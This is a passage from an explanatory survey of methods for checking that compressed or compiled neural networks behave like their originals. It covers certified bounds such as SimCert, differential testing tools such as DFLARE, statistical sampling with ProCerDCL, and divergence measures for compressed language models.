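Giving up the guarantee on 0.01% of the region allowed pixel changes 9% to 20% larger. (The paper's discussion gives the minimum gain as 15.7%, but the gain in the first row is smaller.) The improvement over PROVEN's inequality was greater on MNIST, at 53% for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 44% for one with four. On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, SimCert's lower and upper limits on the share of inputs where the networks agree were also closer together, and its advantage was clearest at the tightest tolerances.

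### Looking for disagreements

Differential testing instead runs both networks on many inputs and looks for one on which they disagree. A single disagreement refutes Top-1 equivalence, and the method works on networks far too large for any verifier.

Good tools actively search for inputs on which the two networks disagree. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) introduces DFLARE, which starts with an image on which the original and compressed networks agree and looks for an altered version on which they don't. It favours alterations that increase the difference between the two outputs or put the networks into states not seen before. In one case, it produced an image that the original network correctly labelled a great white shark and the compressed one labelled a marimba. Across 21 pairs of networks, DFLARE found a disagreement for every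 starting image. An earlier tool, DiffChaser, succeeded on fewer than 90% of the images for three quantized CIFAR-10 networks.

Even if a search finds no disagreement, the networks may still disagree somewhere. Random sampling can bound how common disagreements are, but it takes many samples. If two networks disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing every disagreement, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 3,000 random tests with no disagreements.

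ProCerDCL automates this kind of test for compilers, which rearrange a network's arithmetic to make it run faster and can change its rounding as a result. The tool draws random inputs near a chosen example and compares the labels from the reference and compiled versions. After each batch, it updates the range of plausible disagreement rates, correcting for repeated looks at the data. It accepts the compiled network if the whole range is below a chosen limit and rejects it if the whole range is above a slightly higher one. If neither happens before the tool reaches its maximum number of samples, the result is inconclusive.

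With a limit of 0.1%, ProCerDCL accepted 817 of 840 example-compiler pairs, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. The limit on the chance of error applies to each check separately, so a few of the 840 verdicts could be wrong. The method assumes that a network always gives the same answer to the same input, regardless of what else is in the batch.

Random sampling is a serious alternative to SimCert because both methods certify agreement on a share of the input region. About 30,000 random inputs without a violation are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that two networks agree on at least 99.99% of the region. About 138,000 reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to one in a million. Running two MNIST networks that many times is quick, and the result does not depend on how loose the difference bounds are. Sampling also tests the networks as they run, including their rounding. SimCert's certificate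 carries no sampling risk, but this advantage matters little when more samples can make that risk negligible. However, no number of random tests can replace a proof that covers every input.

For compressed language models, researchers mostly measure disagreement rather than try to bound it. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes work that compares the probabilities the original and compressed models assign to possible outputs, often using KL divergence. It cites a study by Nikolić and colleagues, which found that KL divergence reflects how much two models disagree but not in which direction. Research on retrained models also counts "negative flips", answers that change from right to wrong. These measurements describe only the tested inputs, so the models may still give different answers to a new prompt.
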